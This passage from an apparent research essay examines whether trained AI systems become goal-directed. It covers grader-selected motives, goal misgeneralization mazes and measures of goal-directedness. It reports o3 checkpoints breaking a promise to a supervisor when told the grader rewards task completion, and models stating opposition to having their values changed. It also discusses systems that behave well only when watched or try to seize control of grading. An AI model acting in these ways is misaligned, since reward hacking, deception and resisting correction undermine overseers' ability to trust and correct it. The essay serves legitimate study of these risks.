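Most of these agents start work when a user makes a request or when an event occurs, such as an email arriving. Some of the chat assistants take one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, continue until the task is done, and the user can't easily steer them while they work. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents near or at the top of their autonomy scale, where the user only observes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how people classify agents, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is compatible with Staufer and colleagues' rating, because the survey describes full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and users still choose a browser agent's tasks.

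The market partly fits Drexler's account, since customers mostly buy help with particular tasks. But nearly all the indexed agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, three families of general-purpose models, so training a single system for very different kinds of work seems to have a large advantage. (The index doesn't show how common narrow services are, because Staufer and colleagues left out products that work in only one domain.) A service may therefore have a narrow job but contain a model that could do almost any other job. Its instructions and tools limit what it does, and a developer can change both far more easily than Drexler's separately trained components.

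These products are good evidence that people will build systems that are goal-directed during a task, but weak evidence about lasting goals, because developers can sell a product without them. If such goals appear, they may be a by-product of training.

### What a high score selects

A developer can use reinforcement learning on any task whose result a program can check. Suppose the task is to write software. The model makes several attempts, and a program called a grader runs tests on each one, giving it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. It repeats this for a very large number of tasks. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution or tell it how to find one.

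This gives us some reason to expect goal-directedness. The grader responds only to results, so training strengthens whatever ways of thinking lead to results across many different tasks, and Yudkowsky relied on this when he said that training would penalise strategies that go round in circles. But the grader can't tell why an attempt succeeded. Several quite different models could all get a perfect score:

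| What drives the model | The tests are sound | The tests have a fault | Nobody is testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks software that works | Writes good software and passes | Writes good software and may fail | Writes good software |
| It seeks a high score | Writes good software and passes | Exploits the fault and passes | Hard to predict |
| It follows habits that worked in training | Writes good software and passes | Depends on the habits | Writes good software if the task is familiar |

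An invented example shows how training might choose between the first two models. Suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average score. If all the tests are sound, both motives score 1 and their relative influence stays the same. But if one test in 20 has a fault, the motive to write good software might score 0 on it while the motive to get a high score gets 1. Their averages are then 0.95 and 1. If they start with equal influence, the motive to get a high score will have about 170 times as much after 100 rounds. Real training adjusts a great many numbers in a network and doesn't choose between ready-made motives, but the example shows why small faults in a grader can matter a lot.

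Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out reasoning of this kind in December 2025 as the behavioural selection model. Under this model, we predict what will motivate a trained system by asking which motivations lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen them. A motivation need not be a coherent long-term goal. For example, an urge to run the tests once more before handing in the work would survive training if it led to higher scores, even if the system wanted nothing else. The model therefore gives us a list of candidate motivations, and we need other information to choose between them, such as which are easiest for a network to learn.

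A system with a long-term goal belongs on the list too. One commenter on Shah's 2019 post doubted that a trained system would care only about the current episode. If it had learned to value something because doing so led to reward, it might still value that thing in later episodes. Another commenter replied that an agent would get no reward for spending an episode earning money for later, so training would weaken that tendency. This is right about an agent that neglects the task. But training wouldn't weaken the long-term goal of an agent that does the task well to further that goal, like the small superintelligence that Yudkowsky imagined inside a language model. So training on results doesn't reliably remove long-term goals, though it doesn't require them.

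### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

An early experiment with much simpler agents shows how training can produce an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys.

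In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting to open a chest. Langosco and colleagues then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, while a chest remained unopened.

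The agent could still navigate unfamiliar mazes, so it hadn't simply become incompetent. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze, helps explain why training didn't correct the mistake. An agent that values both keys and chests behaves almost correctly in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, because it soon runs out of keys and opens chests anyway. With ten keys and three chests, it usually makes long detours.

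The agent seems at least roughly goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because the description "it is trying to collect keys" predicts much of what it does in the new mazes. But it also chases the pictures in the corner, which suggests that it just has a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key. An agent that wanted to possess keys would have no reason to chase a picture of the ones it already had. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in most mazes, so the result is better evidence of how goals can go wrong than of whether the agent had one.

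More varied training often helps an agent learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper by other researchers, repeated the experiment. When the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. But in another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept heading for the corner until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area during training. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, and developers can vary only the features they have thought of.

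Varied training mazes also can't correct a model that seeks a high score. In a maze with plenty of keys, the key collector scores lower than it could, so training can weaken its tendency to pursue keys. A score-seeker pursues the score itself, so it scores highly in every maze the developer can devise.

### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Turner's theorems about power-seeking concern agents that already maximise a reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he denied that reinforcement learning usually produces such agents, even when the trained system is very intelligent. If a developer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever the robot was doing when it got the reward, such as recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it in the bin. The robot may come to care about rubbish without ever thinking about reward. Turner described reward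 as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", rather than as a measure of how good each outcome is.

Langosco and colleagues had already found some support for this in CoinRun. One part of their agent chose actions, and another estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. These estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made the wall passable, an agent that followed the estimates would have stayed beside it. Their agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't even pursuing the situations it rated highest.

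Critics accepted that a trained agent might not seek reward but doubted that this would last. If people rate an AI's work, the AI can nearly always do slightly better by asking what will please the raters than by asking what the task requires. Training should then gradually strengthen the habit of thinking about the raters. A defender of a weaker form of Turner's view answered that training can favour one way of thinking for reasons unrelated to the score it earns. An agent that already cares about the task might also avoid situations in which it would learn to care about reward instead, as many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicts.

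Some evidence now supports Turner's critics. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training it further on invented documents. One set of documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set said the opposite. Both versions then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task.

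| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preferences made a difference of 16 percentage points for the early copy and 78 for the late one. If the late copy had acted mainly on what OpenAI's leaders wanted, the difference would have been in the opposite direction.

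Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless matters of style, such as whether programs should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or invented European laws. The results changed much less during training when the documents set these other authorities against each other. The grader's influence grew clearly on some tasks, but its growth was small or uncertain on others, and the reason for this difference is unknown.

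These results come from unfinished versions of one model on programming and similar tasks, so they don't show how a finished product behaves. They also don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a system as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants approval as an end or as a means to something else. Turner could therefore still be right that training strengthens whatever thoughts led to reward, which in this case seem to have included thoughts about the grader. But the results make it harder to maintain that trained systems won't come to pursue reward.

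A system is goal-directed if it works out what a grader will reward and does it, even in new situations. But if its goal is only to get a high score on the current task, it lacks the long horizon and wide scope that the risk case requires. Højmark and colleagues worry that a strong enough reward-seeker might try to seize control of the grading, which would give it a reason to seek power. Whether it would try depends on how far ahead it plans and whether its goal includes future scores.

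### Premises that experience could overturn

Every important premise in these arguments is empirical, so each could turn out to be false:

- **Customers will want AI to manage long projects with little supervision.** This would be wrong if bounded services with regular human approval did the same work as well and as cheaply, or if customers kept preferring them after trying both.
- **Competition will defeat caution.** A few costly accidents, strict liability or an agreement that developers could enforce would make the more autonomous designs less profitable. Evidence that developers gave up sales to keep a system under closer supervision, and stayed in business, would count against the premise.
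- **Training on results produces systems that pursue results, and not just useful habits.** We would have reason to doubt this if heavily trained systems kept failing when familiar methods stopped working, even though they had the knowledge to find another way.
- **The goals that training produces will reach beyond the task.** This is the premise with the least support. A developer could test it by training similar models on tasks of different lengths and then giving them chances to sacrifice a score now for a larger gain later. If longer training tasks made no difference to how far ahead the models looked, the expectation that long projects will produce long-term goals would lose much of its force. A model that hid such a goal might refuse the sacrifice, however, so a negative result would be less informative than a positive one.

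## Can a system's behaviour show that it is goal-directed?

Training can leave a system with any of several motives that earn the same score, so we have to study the system itself to find out which one it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Dennett contrasts two ways of predicting what a thing will do. When we take the physical stance, we start from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which follows directly from Newton's laws.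 A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as AlphaGo, whose move-proposing neural network plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

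Whether behaviour shows that a system is goal-directed depends on which other explanations we consider. Shah objected that many people's best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter replied that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser that best describes the system. This answers only part of the objection, because those people would predict the laptop better if they knew how it worked. We therefore need a way to compare the intentional stance with good mechanical explanations.

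### The shorter program

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez distinguishes two ways in which a model can be efficient. It may save time, as when we predict a chess program's moves by asking how we would try to win instead of working through its code by hand. Or it may compress the behaviour, so that a shorter program is enough to predict it.

Suppose we want a program that predicts the movements of Shah's twitching robot. We could write one that prints "it twitches again" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out what each possible movement would lead to, and picks the movement that scores highest on the utility function made to fit the twitching. The second program is much longer, and its predictions are no better. This is still true if the robot twitches in a complicated pattern, because both programs then have to include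 the pattern, the second in its utility function. The robot therefore fails the test, although it maximises a utility function perfectly.

For a strong chess program, the description that includes a goal is the shorter one. A list of its move in every position would be enormous, while the rules of chess, a search method and the aim of checkmate fit into a short program.

The lengths of the two descriptions depend on the programming language. But a translator of fixed length can convert any program from one language to another, so two people who use different languages will disagree about a length by at most a fixed amount. That difference hardly matters if describing a system by its goal saves millions of characters. For a thermostat, where the two descriptions are almost the same length, the choice of language could decide the answer.

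A commenter objected that the test doesn't help us judge a proposed design. To learn whether a utility function gives the shortest prediction of a system, we first have to work out how the system would behave, and then we could check directly whether it would deceive us. The objection is fair for systems that nobody has built. But if a system already exists, we can observe it in some situations and use the shortest description to predict what it will do in others.

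### Weighing the two hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation with Bayes' rule. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a function it tries to maximise. If we consider the two equally likely at first, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and *M*_d is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. The agents needn't be perfect. Each one takes a best action most of the time and makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

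To try this out, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The calculation gave these results:

| What the triangle did | More probable hypothesis | Approximate odds |
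|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to one |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to one |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to one |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. Tests of competence would rank the direct trip higher. *Defining AI Agents* gives a common score for navigation, which multiplies success by the length of the shortest path and divides by the length of the path taken. The direct trip would score 1 and the clumsy one 36/66, or about 0.55.

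The random walk shows the danger of considering only two hypotheses, since neither fits it well. The observed walk is about 20 times more probable under a third hypothesis, that each of the four moves always has a probability of ¼, than under the device hypothesis. The calculation can't show this, because it assumes that one of the original two is true.

The result also depends on what we assume about agents. On another trip, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. If we assume that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, this path favours the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. But if an agent can occasionally change its goal, the same path favours the agent hypothesis by hundreds of trillions to one.

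Similar choices arise for devices. If any program counts as a device, then a program that contains a goal and a planner is also a device, so behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis only by a limited amount, which depends roughly on the length of the planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But their framework doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals to compensate. Different observers could reasonably set these penalties differently, which Orseau and colleagues accept, since they describe the result as a subjective probability.

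### What if the actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as something designed to stop it, but the rock isn't trying to do so. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues may classify the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that the method doesn't work for very simple choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, we can describe its behaviour in a word, and a goal can't make that description shorter.

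"Discovering Agents" proposes a causal test: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay.

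In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of trials, and if it chooses left, in 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, choosing left gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese. After enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left, while a clockwork mouse that always sets off to the right won't change.

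We can also use this test to separate ends from means. The mouse responds to the ice because the ice affects where it lands, and so whether it gets the cheese. Suppose the experimenter makes its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it lands. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If it keeps adjusting its choices to land on the right-hand square, it values the square itself. The mouse's behaviour might also change for some reason unrelated to its effects. To check for this, the experimenter can make the mouse's choices have no effect at all. A response that persists can't be an attempt to bring something about.

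Kenton and colleagues apply the idea to systems that recommend content. One proposed design would choose items by predicted clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would have no incentive to change those opinions. But the predictions may be based on earlier users' clicks. If people then started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which means that this influence would not be merely a side effect.

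A thermostat fails this test, although its use of feedback makes it goal-directed in the older sense of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. It responds when the room gets colder, but if an engineer altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt because training has stopped. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

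We therefore need to say which system we are testing. The risk case is about what an AI will do after its developers release it. If only the training process can adapt, the released system may fail badly in new circumstances, but it won't find new ways around an obstacle. A system that can learn about a change from a written message, such as a language model, might adapt without further training and so pass the test by itself.

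A negative result is hard to interpret, because the system may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly if the agents know about every change and respond to it optimally. The procedure's output also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. If two agents share a goal, such as a person and a robot that assists her, the procedure will treat them as one agent.

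### A score for goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. A system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function *U* to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by supposing that it is optimising *U*. We calculate the score in three steps:

1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve.
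2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how successful it is.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the system, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

The result is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π\*(*D* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

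Here π is the system's policy and π\* is a policy from step 2 that maximises the total. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, with *n* options at each, and *o* is what the system observes before deciding. E is the average over the situations that arise when the system follows π. The total is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. One toss of a fair coin carries 0.69 nats.

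Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which achieves the goal, and it picks that option in 90% of trials. The best predictor from step 2 assigns the goal option a probability of 0.9. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, while random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. If the agent always picks the goal option, the best predictor assigns that option a probability of 1, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

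These scores tell us how fast evidence builds up. If the agent picks the goal option in nine of ten trials, a policy that picks it 90% of the time makes the observed choices about 40 times more probable than chance does:

| Share of trials in which the agent picks the goal option | MEG, in nats per trial | Odds against chance after ten typical trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 7 to 1 |
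| 90% | 0.37 | 40 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 40 to 1 |

The agent in the last row picks the goal option only one time in ten, but it gets the same score as the 90% agent. It avoids the option as reliably as the 90% agent seeks it, and the score measures only how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

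Multiplying all the utilities by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the system can't affect the goal. It also tends to be lower for easy goals, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid while avoiding a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues widened its target from one square to three, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score from this method stayed between about 32 and 36 for all target sizes, because the agent always made for the nearest target squares, and a utility function that rewarded reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been given.

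### Letting every utility function in

When we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest. The class has to be limited. Consider a mouse that always goes right, in a maze where the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right:

| Mouse | Score if utility depends only on getting the cheese | Score if utility may depend on anything the mouse sees and does |
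|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese in 90% of trials | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance, so it scores 0 in the middle column. But a utility function that gives 1 for going right and 0 for going left predicts its behaviour perfectly, so in the last column this mouse scores as high as the one that always finds the cheese. The lookup table for noughts and crosses also gets the highest possible score, under the utility function built from its own entries. The score in the last column therefore can't distinguish between policies that don't choose at random.

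MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the experimenter name the variables that utility may depend on and leave out the system's own actions. They say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes. Another solution they mention is to penalise complicated utility functions, which would bring the measure closer to Fernandez's test.

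A system's score may be low if it pursues something that isn't among the named variables. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness those variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean the system has no goal.

They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week's results only through tomorrow's, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's results must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An experimenter can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals without waiting a week. But the argument for risk requires long-term goals, and a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system pursues tomorrow's result for its own sake or as a step towards something later.

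A more serious limitation is that the score covers only the situations the system meets while following its policy. The minimax player and the table copied from it make the same moves in ordinary games, so they get the same score. Their moves differ only in something like the reversed game. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating the score after deliberate changes to the environment, as in the causal test, but leave this to future work. Their experiments used small grids, and they say the calculation may be impractical for much larger problems.

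### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the difficulties are more fundamental, and several of their objections concern MacDermott and colleagues' formula. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants some, so a mouse wandering at random behaves optimally. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's behaviour again can't be evidence for or against its wanting to get there.

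The formula gives a score of 0 in both cases. When every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it is pure guessing, so the prediction can't beat guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this only means that we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a maze without any, so the test needs a maze that contains cheese.

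Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about precision is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a wide margin or to win within an hour. For any goal, we can add another condition and get a slightly different goal that fits the same matches. They doubt that we can tell such goals apart in general without an exact definition of each, and exact definitions may not carry over from toy examples to the real world.

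Real agents affect each other. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A model that treats the second mouse as part of the environment will be tractable but may predict badly.

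One might hope to avoid these problems by looking for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard raise three objections to this:

- Different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, and even a single system may have several ways of doing so. What researchers learn from one network may not help them with the next.
- Part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow.
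- A system may reach its goals without representing them at all. A study of mice found brain cells that tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, whatever the particular destination.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (its internal numbers) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in a network, though they acknowledge that their program may be at fault. The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The networks sorted data points and had no outcomes to pursue, and methods that study a network's activity while it works might succeed where reading its raw weights failed. Running the networks on examples from each task would probably also have shown which task each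 had learned.

A defender of measurement can accept Rajcic and Søgaard's view that a score describes only how well a model fits a system, and still deny that this makes the score subjective. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, anyone who uses the same candidate goals, variables and environment will calculate 0.37 for the 90% agent. MacDermott and colleagues make their definition relative to these choices, and Kenton and colleagues say that a choice of variables amounts to a frame in which to model the system.

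The purpose of the measurement can also guide the choice of frame. People assessing an AI don't need to know its goal in every detail, but they may need to know whether supposing that it is trying to keep running, or to gain control of a server, predicts its behaviour well. The system's score for each of these candidate goals could be zero. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their remaining objection is that the list of candidates may leave out the goal that matters, and that two candidates on it may both fit everything we have observed.

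### Which observations help

Before running any of these tests, we should ask which rival explanation it is supposed to rule out:

| Rival hypotheses | Situations that don't help | Situations that do |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse wants cheese, or it moves at random | Every path leads to cheese, or none does | Few paths lead to cheese |
| The mouse wants cheese, or it always goes right | The cheese is always on the right | The cheese changes sides, or the ice reverses the mouse's moves |
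| The CoinRun agent wants the coin, or the end of the level | The coin is at the end | Somebody moves the coin |
| A system cares about next week, or only about tomorrow | Tomorrow's result determines next week's | Tomorrow's result no longer affects next week's |
| A system wants to help, or behaves well only when watched | It believes that people are watching | It believes that nobody is watching |

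More data can't make up for a badly chosen situation, as with ordinary games of noughts and crosses. But for dangerous goals, we can't safely create the most informative situations in the real world. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend realistic simulations in which many agents interact, so that researchers can see how persistent the agents' behaviour is as conditions change, without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that the results are useful only if the simulation is realistic enough, and that people may later use AI in ways nobody has simulated.

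The last pair in the table is the hardest to separate, because the experimenter has to control what the system believes. If both systems can recognise a simulation, the helpful one and the one that only pretends to be helpful will behave alike in it, however realistic the rest of the scenario is. Observers then need either a situation the system takes to be real or evidence from inside the system about whether it knows it is being tested.

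## What have tests of language models found?

The most direct way to look for goals in a language model is to ask it what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models such questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In each prompt, they asked the model to choose between two of these events by replying only "A" or "B". The order of the options can affect the answer, so they asked each question in both orders.

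They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the function gives each event an average utility μ and a variance σ². It predicts how often the model will choose event 1 over event 2:

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Here Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish has 0, each with a variance of ½, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

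No utility function can predict a model's answers well if its preferences often go in circles. These functions fit better as models got larger, and in the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when the gamble depended on who won an election.

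This result goes beyond Shah's point that every policy maximises some utility function, because the fitted utilities depend only on the events and also predict answers that Mazeika and colleagues hadn't used to fit them. So the study supports the claim that large models have roughly coherent stated preferences over outcomes. It is weaker evidence about Completeness, because a model that has no preference must still pick a letter. A model that picks each option half the time may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

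Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be more opposed to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. However, larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

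Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the models were only answering questions about what they would do.

They also found some internal evidence. A linear probe is a simple program trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. In the largest models, probes predicted the utilities nearly as well as the fitted function did. But on the internal reading of goal-directedness, a representation of an outcome must also help select actions, which a probe can't show.

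### Do the rankings affect what models do?

We can infer from a model's coherent answers that it pursues goals only if we also assume that it will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A film critic, for example, can rank 500 films consistently without trying to get any of them made. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this assumption on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

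They first repeated the preference questions, using outcomes such as saving a number of people from a certain country or adopting a certain policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the answers not used in the fitting, so these models also had coherent rankings.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of entries by the same model, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

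If the rankings motivated the models, the entries with highly ranked outcomes should have won more often. But they won about half the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that the quality of the writing could change at all:

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
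|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% (not distinguishable from chance) |
| An appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The outcomes also don't seem to have been too trivial to matter. A bigger difference in utility had no more effect than a small one, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. The result was similar when the models could reason before writing their essays.

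Grace's argument about pressure towards coherence applies only to a system that already has some drive towards something. In these tasks, the orderly rankings provided no measurable evidence of such a drive. A model may simply be able to produce a coherent ranking when asked, much as it can summarise a novel.

The last row of the table complicates this, because the models wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. The models may have been trying to lose, or the harmful text may have disrupted their writing. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by having the harm happen if the model loses. A model trying to prevent the harm would then write better than usual.

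Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models of the time because of the cost, and they accept that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings. They cite an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. Giving advice is more like answering a question about preferences than writing a good translation is. So we should expect stated preferences to matter most when a model's task is to choose between outcomes. This could include some important decisions if people let AI systems make them.

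### Ability and effort

If a model does a task badly, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They score it by comparing a model's actual result with the result it could have achieved:

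goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers of 18 cm but builds towers of 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and can only build towers of 16 cm scores 1 if it builds them that high.

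To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test it on each part of the task separately and then simulate the whole task. The important part here is measuring the blocks. Each reading has a random error of about 10%, so a reading of an 8 cm block will typically be off by 0.8 cm. A model can get a good estimate by averaging repeated readings, since the average of 16 will be off by only about 0.2 cm.

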